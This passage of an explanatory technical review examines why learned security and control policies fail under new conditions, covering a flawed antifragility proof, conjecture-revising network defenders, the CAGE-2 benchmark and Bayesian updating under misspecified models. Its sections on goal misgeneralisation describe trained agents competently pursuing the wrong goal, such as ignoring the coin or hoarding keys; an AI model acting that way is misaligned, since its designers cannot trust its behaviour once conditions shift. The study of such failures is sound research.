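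### The antifragility theorem

Panda and Guo also offer a proof that their system is antifragile. By their definition, an antifragile system responds to stronger or unfamiliar attacks by improving its expected reward over time. The theorem says that if an unseen attack changes slowly or in steps, the expected reward eventually keeps rising:

lim dE[R_t]/dt > 0, as t goes to infinity

The proof begins with an assumption that the reward under attack, R_t, stays within a certain distance of the reward R₀ that the ordinary policy earns on clean observations. That distance is a constant L times the shift d_t in the critics' values:

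R₀ − L d_t ≤ E[R_t] ≤ R₀ + L d_t

Panda and Guo differentiate both sides of the left-hand inequality and conclude that the reward must rise at least as fast as its lower bound. They expect the switcher to find policies with ever smaller shifts, which they argue would raise the lower bound and therefore the reward.

This step is invalid because expected reward can fall while its lower bound rises. If R₀ is 10, L is 1 and d_t shrinks from 3 to 1, the lower bound rises from 7 to 9. A drone's expected reward could drop from 9.5 to 9 over the same period and still satisfy the assumption throughout.

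The theorem's conclusion also conflicts with its assumption. In this example the reward must end up between 9 and 11, so it cannot keep rising at a rate that stays above zero. More generally, a shrinking d_t keeps the reward within a narrowing band around R₀. Fixing the differentiation step would therefore not make the theorem true as stated.

The proof also does not match the idea of antifragility, which concerns what happens when attacks get stronger, because it requires the shift d_t to fall. In Panda and Guo's own experiments, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the attack. A stronger attack therefore lowers the guaranteed reward, as one would expect of an ordinary system.

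After an attack changes, a good switcher may still recover some of the lost reward by moving to a better policy in the library. Antifragility is a stronger claim, and to support it an experiment would have to show that an attack made the drone fly better than it did before. Panda and Guo report that switching preserves performance under spoofing, which is useful but is not antifragility.

They also acknowledge that their assumptions may fail when an adversary's behaviour is highly dynamic or changes abruptly, and suggest adding a separate method to detect such changes. This is a large exception for a system meant to handle new attacks, because a capable attacker can choose when to change tactics.

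### A network defender that revises its conjectures

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats unfamiliar conditions more carefully. Its method, Conjectural Online Learning (COL), assumes that the defender's model may be wrong. The defender holds a conjecture, which is a set of probabilities over possible models, and the true model may have a probability of zero.

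The motivating example is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. The attackers wanted to destroy data, but security researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. This mistake delayed effective responses.

COL represents an intrusion as a game between one attacker and one defender. The state is the number of compromised servers, s. At each step, the attacker either tries to compromise another server, succeeding with a fixed probability, or waits. The defender either recovers the servers, which returns s to zero, or waits. The defender's cost for a step is:

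sᵖ, if the defender waits

q − r, if the defender recovers the servers during an intrusion

q, if the defender recovers them and there was no intrusion

When p and q are 1 and r is 0.5, the penalty is 3 per step for ignoring three compromised servers, 0.5 for recovering them, and 1 for a false alarm. The attacker tries to maximize the total penalty.

Hammar and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the true state and everything the defender sees, while the defender sees only intrusion alerts. They give several reasons for assuming such a well-informed attacker, including insider attacks and the difficulty of knowing what an attacker has learned. The assumption also makes the game easier to solve. It is conservative for evaluating a defence, since real attackers usually know less.

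At each step, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the game's parameters, which can change over time, and for how many steps ahead the attacker plans. It then uses rollout to choose an action that works well against the conjectured attacker. The attacker in the model revises its own conjectures in the same way, so unlike the drone's simulated attackers, it learns about its opponent during the game.

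This kind of inference can distinguish between the attackers a defender has considered, but it can mistake a different attacker for one of them. In a simplified example, the defender initially considers two attackers equally likely: an eager one that attacks in 80% of hours and a patient one that attacks in 20%. An alert occurs with probability 0.8 in an hour with an attack and 0.1 in an hour without one. The probability of a silent hour is therefore 0.34 with the eager attacker and 0.76 with the patient one, so three silent hours raise the probability of the patient attacker from 0.5 to 0.92. That is a sensible conclusion if the attacker is one of these two. But an eager attacker whose tools evade the detector would produce the same silence, and the defender would still conclude that the attacker was probably patient.

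Under conditions they regard as reasonable, Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to those that best fit what the players observe. They describe the result as a variant of the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally given a conjecture that may be false. This guarantee is more realistic than one that assumes the correct model is among the candidates, but its usefulness depends on which candidates are included.

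The server from earlier has a 0.05 chance of compromise each hour and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If new tools have cut the true detection rate to 0.3 but the defender considers only 0.6 and 0.8, the evidence will eventually favour 0.6, which is closer. An alert then raises the belief in a compromise to 0.24, just under the threshold of 0.25, so the defender waits. The correct belief is 0.14, which is also under the threshold, so waiting is the right decision even though the model is wrong. If the closest candidate had been 0.7, the belief would have been 0.27 and the defender would have gone on restoring the server needlessly.

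Convergence can also be slow. The two candidates predict alerts in 12.5% and 13.5% of hours, while the true figure is 11%. A defender that starts with equal probabilities on both would typically need about 1,700 hours, or ten weeks, to favour 0.6 by 20 to 1, and an intruder could finish an attack long before then.

### From the digital twin to a real network

Hammar and colleagues tested COL on a digital twin, a working copy of an organisation's network built from 64 virtual servers. They ran ten types of attack and the defender's responses on the twin, and recorded the monitoring systems' output. They used these measurements to estimate the statistics for a simulation, in which they studied how COL learns. They also ran COL on the twin and compared it with Snort, a widely used system that detects and blocks intrusions.

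COL reportedly converged faster than current reinforcement learning methods in simulation. Part of this advantage probably comes from rollout starting with a model of the game, whereas many reinforcement learners have to discover the consequences of their actions through trial and error. The faster convergence is a practical reason to prefer COL for an operator who can write down a good model, but it does not show that COL learns faster from the same information.

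The comparison on the twin is stronger evidence because real software produced the alerts. COL blocked a larger percentage of attack attempts than Snort and also let more client requests through. Both measures are needed because a defender could block every attack by shutting the network down. However, Snort and COL work in quite different ways, so it is unclear how much COL's learning contributed to the result. Comparing COL with a version whose first conjecture is frozen would test this better.

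Hammar and colleagues report that their system adapted to changes in network traffic on the twin. Client activity alters the alerts without compromising any server, so this is an observation shift, the kind missing from the studies that Wibowo and colleagues sorted. That makes the result more valuable than another test against a familiar attacker. But it does not show that the system can adapt to a new method of attack, which could change the alerts in ways that none of the conjectures describe.

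COL cannot represent some threats. Recovery always works in the game, so it excludes an attacker who has corrupted the clean copies. All compromised servers count the same, whether they hold a public web page or the passwords for the whole organisation. This simplification makes the problem manageable, since 64 servers give only 65 possible counts, compared with about 18 billion billion combinations of clean and compromised machines. The attacker's goal is also fixed as the opposite of the defender's, so updating its probabilities would not let this defender correct the original mistake about NotPetya, which was confusing destruction with extortion.

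Hammar and colleagues have published 6,400 recorded attack traces and the software for building the twin. Other researchers could use them for a harder test, fitting the defender's statistics to nine of the ten attack types and then running the tenth. The people who built the system would still have chosen all ten attack types.

In CAGE-2, a public network-defence benchmark released in 2022, the organisers choose the attackers, not the defender's designers. The benchmark simulates a network of 13 machines in three zones. The defender can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up decoys. It loses points as the attacker gains control, with the heaviest penalty for disruption of a critical server in the innermost zone. The attackers are fixed scripts. One starts with the network layout and heads straight for the critical server, while another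 explores the network as it goes.

However, designers can study these scripts and train against them. For a defender that tracks a belief, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about which script is running and how far it has got. A high score is good evidence that the defender can tell known attackers apart and respond in time. To learn how it handles new attackers, the organisers would have to run a script the designers had never seen.

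## Why do learned policies fail when conditions differ from training?

Two policies that earn the same reward in training can behave very differently in other conditions, and the training reward alone can't distinguish between them. A defender can therefore beat both of CAGE-2's scripted attackers and still lose badly to a new one. The policy may rely on a misleading cue, make a small error that leads to larger ones, or pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

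### Clues that work only in training

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that pulls a lever to operate a door. The door's position determines both the agent's reward and the state of a light. The light doesn't affect the reward, but an agent that learns only from correlations is likely to conclude that it does. If someone later rewires the light, the policy may fail even though the lever and the door work as before.

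The same thing can happen to the defender of a single server. Suppose every intrusion in the training data happens between midnight and 6 a.m., because the people who recorded the data ran their attack scripts overnight. The compromise rate still averages 0.05 per hour, but it is 0.20 at night and zero by day. The best policy for this data restores the server after night-time alerts and ignores daytime ones. Its average hourly cost is 0.50, compared with 0.875 for acting on every alert.

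Real intruders attack at any hour, which raises the policy's cost to 0.97 and missed compromises from 10 to 40 per 1,000 hours. The policy is then worse than acting on every alert, which would still have a cost of 0.875. The designers get no warning because the clue improves every score they can measure on their own data. Fresh recordings made in the same way would not reveal the problem either.

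### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A policy's mistakes change the situations it faces next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one picture doesn't make the next one harder. For example, a driving policy trained mostly on views from the middle of the lane may drift slightly towards the kerb, where the view is less familiar and another steering error is more likely.

Successful training can make a policy more likely to fail when conditions change. A network defense policy that has learned to stop intrusions early rarely encounters a network with five compromised machines, so it learns little about handling that situation. If a slow response later lets an intruder spread that far, the policy is poorly prepared to respond.

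Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000. If it recovers at once, it averages 0.1 bad steps in a run of 100. If it never recovers from its first mistake, so that every later step is also bad, it averages 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8. Most policies fall somewhere between these extremes. A low error rate per step is therefore weak evidence of reliability over a long run unless the designers have also tested recovery, for example by starting some runs with several machines already compromised.

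### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can also keep all its skill but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with neural networks. The paper's best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

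In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

This failure differs from reward misspecification because the reward was correct. A misspecified reward gives a high score to behaviour the designers don't want. In this case, the behaviour scores badly on the designers' reward, but only after conditions change.

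Other experiments produced different wrong goals:

- In a maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
- In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

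The chest game is perhaps the most relevant to practical work, because collecting keys helped earn the reward as long as keys were scarce. A network defender could similarly learn to keep the alert count low, which would work until an attacker found a way to act without raising alerts.

"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of that behaviour, that the agent is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent's reward is low and the first explanation fits better. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

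Inspecting the agent's own estimates of future reward would not reliably show that it had learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the critic, the network that makes these estimates, gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had learned to go right, even past the positions the critic valued most.

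### Why limited training calls for hedging

The best policy for the training conditions can be the wrong one for new conditions, even when there is no misleading clue. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that shows exactly where the otters are, or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. After enough practice in a few zoos, the robot reads those zoos' maps perfectly, so using the map is the best policy in training. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, peeking would be better in a new zoo.

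The map contains all the information the robot needs, so in the usual sense nothing is hidden. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read unfamiliar maps. Ghosh and colleagues show that this ignorance has the same effect as a hidden state. Many models of the world are consistent with the training data, and the policy has to act without knowing which one is true. Its expected return in new conditions is:

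J(π) = Σ P(m | training data) × E[ G | π, m ], summed over the possible models m

The resulting problem is called an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process, because the hidden part is a gap in knowledge. Its formula is close to that of the Bayes-adaptive process, but the aim is different. The policy has only one attempt in each new setting, so it can't spend a long time exploring in order to do better later.

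Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label, losing a point for each wrong guess until it guesses correctly. A standard reinforcement learner chose one label per picture and kept repeating it, even when it was wrong. That policy is perfect in training, where the first guess is always right. On new pictures, an agent that tried labels in order of likelihood did much better.

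Suppose the probabilities for three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the game stops after 100 guesses. Repeating the most likely label loses 40 points on average, while trying each label in turn, from most to least likely, loses 0.5. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which loses about 1.7 points on average.

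When conditions are uncertain, the best policy may take an action that would be wrong if the conditions were known, whatever they were. Suppose the server's false-alarm rate after a detector update is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and an alert fires. A defender who knew the rate would gain nothing from testing the detector. For a defender who doesn't know it, waiting has an expected loss of 3.48, while learning the rate before choosing cuts the expected loss to 3.21. The test is therefore worth up to 0.27 for this alert alone, and more if the result also guides later decisions. Ordinary training in a simulator with a single false-alarm rate would never teach the policy to run the test.

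Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them into one that keeps any action at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels for each of four video games, LEEP clearly outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new levels as training continued, eventually falling below the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

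These results are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for the remedy. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent everything the training data leave open. Their guarantee for the ideal policy also assumes that the real environment is drawn from the prior, which is reasonable for new levels of the same game but much less so for a new kind of attack.

### What a policy must capture to survive many shifts

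Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a policy that does well under a large set of shifts must have learned a causal model. Such a model specifies how each variable depends on its causes, and therefore what happens when something changes one of the variables.

Correlations alone are not enough to predict what will happen when a system is changed. The frequencies with which the server's alerts and compromises occur together are equally consistent with compromises causing alerts and with alerts causing compromises. If an engineer switches the detector off, the first explanation predicts that compromises will continue as before, and the second predicts that they will change. More data from the same conditions cannot show which explanation is correct without further assumptions.

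The theorem covers shifts that change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as setting it to a fixed value or moving it by a fixed amount, and random mixtures of such changes. It assumes that for every such shift the agent has a policy whose regret, measured against the best policy for that shift, is at most δ.

Richens and Everitt prove that an outsider could then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. When δ is zero, the reconstruction is exact for every variable that influences the reward. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be undetectable. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

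The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. In the server example, judged one hour at a time and without an alert, the best choice is to restore when the probability of compromise exceeds 0.25. Now tell the agent that someone will compromise the server deliberately with probability q, and otherwise leave it alone. If the natural compromise rate is p, the agent should switch from waiting to restoring when:

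q + (1 − q)p = 0.25

If the agent switches at q = 0.21, p must be about 0.05. An agent with a regret of up to 0.2 might switch slightly early or late, so the estimate of p could fall anywhere between 0.037 and 0.063. Repeating this with other shifts reveals the other probabilities and the direction of each causal link.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must cope with shifts in every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe.
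- The best policy must depend on the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing has no need to understand anything.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions.
- The agent's decision must not affect the reward by changing the environment.

The last assumption excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, including most network defence problems, where restoring a server now changes its state an hour later. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems but haven't proved it.

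*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers actions that change the environment, and proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act at random. But these theorems vary the goal and keep the environment fixed, so they don't fill the gap in the causal theorem.

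The causal theorem is most useful to a buyer of such a system as a reason to doubt a vendor who claims low regret under every shift of this kind. That claim can be true only if the training contained enough information to work out the relevant causes, which a log of past alerts usually doesn't provide. A more realistic aim is a policy that copes with a few specified shifts, which the theorem allows even if the policy has learned only part of the causal model.

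### Network defenders on new networks and against new tools

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) tested several defenders, including the runner-up in the CAGE-2 competition, on unseen networks and against an unknown attack. Merely reordering the machines or changing a few connections could significantly harm performance, according to the summary of the network results in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026).

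Much of this failure probably comes from how these defenders receive information. According to *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning* (2025), the simulator behind CAGE-2 turns the network's state into a fixed list of 52 ones and zeros. A policy can learn that a particular position in the list signals danger, but if the machines change order, that position describes a different machine.

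Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, notes that many defenders need retraining when a network's size or layout changes, and proposes extensions that avoid this by using graph neural networks. These process each machine together with its connections, so the order in which machines are listed no longer matters. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also claims that its graph-based agent can defend unseen networks from attackers with novel behaviour. Using a graph is a sensible way to handle new layouts, but it does not obviously protect against new methods of attack.

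Potteiger and colleagues gave the CAGE-2 attacker two new tools. One floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services and can distract the defender. The other breaks into a machine with a 10% chance of detection, compared with 95% for the ordinary method. They then trained attackers against two strong defenders that had never encountered these tools. One defender, CardiffUni, won the competition and chooses between two policies, one for each scripted attacker. The other, KEEP, uses a graph neural network and generalises across network layouts.

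Neither scripted attacker ever disrupted the critical server, but a trained attacker disrupted it in 66% of time steps against CardiffUni without using any new tools. CardiffUni's weakness was therefore its reliance on two familiar scripts, and the new tools added little.

The tools' contribution is clearer for KEEP, because the trained attacker never disrupted the server without them. The table shows KEEP's average loss per episode and the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server, before and after retraining.

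| Tools added | Loss before | Disruption before | Loss after | Disruption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 0% | 35.9 | 0% |
| Flooding | 392.4 | 43% | 21.3 | 0% |
| Stealthy break-in | 757.5 | 71% | 55.2 | 8% |
| Both | 894.1 | 63% | 39.7 | 0% |

Against the scripted attackers, the original KEEP lost 14.9 and 16.8. When the trained attacker had both tools, it raised the loss to more than 50 times those figures, and retraining then cut that loss by about 96%. The retrained versions lost slightly more in absolute terms against the scripted attackers than the original did, between 17.8 and 24.9.

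However, Potteiger and colleagues tested each retrained defender only against the attackers it had trained with, not against a new attacker trained to beat it. The low losses therefore show that KEEP can learn to handle a known opponent, but not how easily a new one could beat it.

The experiment also shows how a weak test can mislead. Potteiger and colleagues trained some attackers with CAGE-2's ordinary reward and others with a staged reward that guided them through the network. When flooding was available, the first stage was to flood at least three machines. With flooding as the only new tool, the ordinary attackers never disrupted the critical server under KEEP's protection, so a tester who used only them would have concluded that flooding was harmless. The guided attackers disrupted the server 43% of the time.

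### Would wider simulation or larger models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that simulating a wider range of conditions helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Designers therefore don't always need to simulate every condition, because a few examples that separate the right goal from the wrong one can help a lot.

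More training examples help only if they are the right ones. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and it still learned the wrong goal. The amount of variation needed also differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within one corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

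Larger models could help with some of these failures. A bigger network with more training might read 99% of new zoo maps correctly, and a robot that did so would be right to trust the map. Size is less likely to help when two goals fit every training example equally well, because the data then give no basis for choosing between them. A model that had also learned from other games might favour the coin, but because of the extra data rather than its size. If Richens and Everitt are right about what robustness requires, the same limit applies to any model whose training data cannot distinguish causes from correlations.

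Wider simulation is therefore most useful when engineers can list what might change, such as wind speed, sensor noise or the number of servers. Preparing for an inventive attacker is much harder. Potteiger and colleagues could retrain KEEP only because they had already added the new tools to the simulator and trained an attacker to use them. An operator could not do either in advance for an unknown tool.

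## Why can Bayesian updating make a system confidently wrong?

Unlike a fixed policy, a system that updates its beliefs during use can learn from what it observes about a tool nobody simulated. But it uses Bayes' rule to weigh each observation by the probabilities in its designers' model. If those probabilities are wrong for the new tool, each update can move the system's belief further from the truth, and more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

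### When silence counts as evidence of safety

Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that an intruder got into the server before midnight, and no one else tries to get in overnight. The intruder's new tools raise an alert in only 10% of hours, which is also the false-alarm rate on a clean server. Alerts and silence therefore carry no information about whether an intruder got in, and the correct belief stays at 0.05 all night.

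The defender still assumes a detection rate of 80%, so it assigns a silent hour a probability of 0.2 if the server is compromised and 0.9 if it is clean. Each silent hour multiplies the odds of a compromise (the probability of a compromise divided by the probability of a clean server) by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Two silent hours lower the defender's estimated probability of a compromise from 0.05 to about 0.003.

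An alert multiplies the odds by 8, but alerts come in only one hour in ten. The typical change per hour is:

8^0.1 × 0.22^0.9 ≈ 0.32

So the odds shrink by about two thirds per hour. After ten hours with one alert, the defender puts the chance of a compromise at about one in 1.8 million. It would then take seven alerts in a row to bring the belief back above the threshold of 0.25, and the chance of that is one in ten million.

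The error is less extreme if a clean server has a 0.05 chance of being compromised every hour, because the model adds that risk back before each update. Even so, if the server has been silent for 24 hours since its last restoration, the defender puts the probability of compromise at about 0.015 when the correct value is 0.71.

### What the belief converges to

Berk published the general result in 1966. When a model is misspecified, so that none of its hypotheses matches the process producing the data, the belief normally concentrates on the hypotheses closest to that process. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

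D(h) = Σ P(o) × ln[ P(o) / P(o | h) ], summed over the observations o

P(o) is how often observation o really occurs, and P(o | h) is how often it would occur if hypothesis h were true. The divergence is zero when the two match for every observation.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for the case of two hypotheses. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the law of large numbers fixes the average size of its terms. After t observations:

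odds of h₁ against h₂ ≈ initial odds × exp( t × [D(h₂) − D(h₁)] )

For the compromised server, the hypothesis "clean" has a divergence of zero because it predicts the alert rate perfectly. "Compromised, with 80% detection" has a divergence of 1.15, which gives the hourly change calculated above, exp(−1.15) = 0.32. The belief converges on "clean" because that hypothesis fits the alerts best, even though it is false.

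Collecting more data generally doesn't remove the effect of a wrong model, though it does reduce the effect of a poor prior, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*.

The closest-fitting hypothesis can also lead to worse actions than one that fits less well. Suppose forensic checks confirm which hours were clean, and the defender uses those hours to choose between two models of the false alarms. About once in 100 hours, a harmless backup job sets off a burst of alerts.

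| Clean hour | True frequency | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.89 | 0.899999 | 0.74 |
| One alert | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Burst of alerts | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Divergence from the truth | | 0.082 | 0.073 |

Model A is right about single alerts, which the defender has to act on, but it gives bursts almost no probability. That error increases model A's divergence so much that the belief settles on model B. Under model B, a single alert raises the belief in a compromise only to 0.14, so the defender ignores it. Bursts, which are unrelated to intruders, therefore raise the average hourly cost from 0.875 to 1.00.

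A wrong model can also lead to the right action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate, when the true rate rises with income. Under their assumptions, the worker's estimate matches the average true rate on extra income at the chosen level of effort, so the worker puts in exactly the right amount of effort. Even so, a good fit to the data doesn't show that a misspecified model will lead to good decisions.

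### Mistakes that survive experience

A system that acts influences the data it learns from. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as defined by Esponda and Pouzo, each player's strategy is the best one given the player's belief, and that belief includes only the models that best fit the data the strategy produces. The belief may still be false. A Nash equilibrium also requires each strategy to be the best one given the player's belief, but the belief must be correct. Hammar and colleagues adapted the Berk-Nash equilibrium for their network defender.

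In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20, so the low price is better. The seller assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting values would be 40 and 3. These predict sales of 10 units at the high price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller would try that price. The disappointing results would then raise the estimate of b. In equilibrium, the seller charges the high price one time in 36 and believes that either price brings in about 66.7.

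The seller loses only about 1.3 per period on average, but never stops making the mistake. Trying both prices could correct the error if the seller only lacked data, but this seller tries both indefinitely and its range of allowed models still excludes the truth. Exploration, the usual remedy in reinforcement learning, therefore won't reliably correct a misspecified model.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They don't prove that it always settles.

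The server's defender can get stuck in the same way. The alert log looks exactly like a clean server's, so the defender keeps waiting as hours pass without an alert. Even if it restored the server, it wouldn't learn whether there had been an intruder unless someone examined the old disk for traces of one.

### More data and a more complex answer

Convergence to the closest hypothesis also depends on mathematical conditions that can fail in ordinary problems. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other quantities.

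Their model assumed the same amount of random noise everywhere, but about half the data points lay exactly at zero with no noise, and the rest were noisy. The best available model used four predictors, while the candidate models had up to 50 in one experiment and up to 100 in another.

The noise-free points caused the problem, even though they looked like easy data. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards models with more and more predictors. Its predictions were poor, and its actual errors were larger than it implied. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 possible predictors than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant, so that the model was correct, standard Bayesian inference did very well and the extra predictors made almost no difference.

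Bayesian updating can make a system confidently wrong because it favors models that give high probability to what happens, while the user wants an accurate estimate of a particular quantity. A mixture of many complicated curves can give what happens a higher probability than any single candidate does, because the curves can agree near zero, where there is no noise, and disagree elsewhere. But their average can still be a bad estimate of that quantity.

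Grünwald and van Ommen call the experiment "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Cross-validation and two other standard methods for choosing models also had serious problems with it, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to Bayesian inference. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a Bayesian system with a wrong model will quickly find the best approximation available.

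### Bayesian neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

Misspecification might seem a smaller worry for neural networks because they have so many adjustable weights. Ordinary training chooses one set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of many sets. Ideally, these sets would disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and the disagreement would warn the user.

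*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where Bayesian averaging made predictions much worse. On ordinary test images, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional one. This contradicts the belief that Bayesian averaging protects a network when its inputs change, although the figures measure accuracy rather than confidence.

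This can happen when some pixels never vary in training. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights that multiply those zeros have no effect on the network's predictions, so the data provide no evidence about them and their distribution stays equal to the prior. If noise later brightens the corners, the Bayesian network multiplies the new values by effectively random weights. Conventional training pushes unused weights towards zero, so a conventional network ignores the corners.

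The same problem can arise whenever some inputs are fixed combinations of others. For example, a network defender might train on logs in which one field is always zero because the company does not yet use a particular protocol. On the first day the company uses it, the field would feed arbitrary values into the defender's calculations.

This failure differs from the one in the regression experiment. Izmailov and colleagues stress that their network could represent a good solution, since conventional training found one. Bayesian updating failed because the data left some weights undetermined. They proposed priors that keep weights small in directions the training data don't cover, and these priors improved accuracy on shifted data.

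Later results are more favourable but mixed:

- Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested approximate Bayesian methods on data with real-world shifts. Combining several separately trained approximations generally improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. This advantage broke down when they fine-tuned large language models.
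- *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used the same costly sampling method as Izmailov and colleagues. With one common activation function, the sampled networks were relatively accurate on unfamiliar data. With another, wide networks made much larger errors.
- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports the best calibration of the methods it compared on three of four large shifts in subject matter. Even so, its average gap between confidence and accuracy on those three was between 11 and 17 percentage points.

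In a classical Bayesian neural network, the distribution over the weights doesn't change in response to a new input, however unfamiliar the input is. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) proposes a prior that depends on the new input, so that uncertainty can grow when the input reveals a gap in the training data. The paper reports substantially better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data.

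These studies suggest that the prior, the approximation and the architecture matter more than whether a network is Bayesian. Some cruder approximations avoid the problem that Izmailov and colleagues found with accurate sampling. A vendor's statement that its policy "uses Bayesian uncertainty" is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### How an attacker can teach a false lesson

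The misleading evidence so far has been accidental, but an attacker has good reason to produce it deliberately. Hammar and colleagues analyze a single-server version of their game in which the defender recovers the server when its belief that the server is compromised exceeds a threshold. They prove that, under a technical assumption, the best response for an attacker who can see this belief is to strike only when it is low enough. An attacker who can also influence the belief could push it down instead of waiting for it to fall.

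Suppose the defender learns the false-alarm rate from hours that forensic checks confirm as clean. It has seen 100 alerts in 1,000 such hours, so its estimate is 0.1 per hour. Restoring after an alert is worthwhile only while the estimate is below about 0.126.

The attacker now sends harmless traffic that matches the detector's rules, triggering an alert in each of the next 31 hours. The checks correctly find the server clean, and the estimate rises to 131/1,031, or 0.127. The attacker then breaks in with ordinary tools. The detector still raises an alert 80% of the time, but the defender ignores the alert.

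The 31 false alarms also prompted 31 needless restorations, which cost the defender 155 in total. Every record in the defender's data is accurate. The mistake is to assume that future alerts will come from the same process as past ones, even though someone else can control that process.

This attack changes what the system learns, whereas an attack that alters a single input to distort a network's uncertainty estimate leaves the learned model unchanged.

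### What the remedies cost

**Discounting old evidence**, as the drone's switching rule does, helps a system adapt when conditions really change, but it also makes the defender easier to fool. A discount of 0.99 per hour gives the data a total weight of about 100 hours, so the attacker who sends harmless traffic needs only three false alarms instead of 31.

Even with no attacker, random variation would keep the estimate above 0.126 about a tenth of the time, and the defender would ignore genuine alerts during those periods. Discounting older observations doesn't help against the quiet intruder, because the recent silence is just as misleading.

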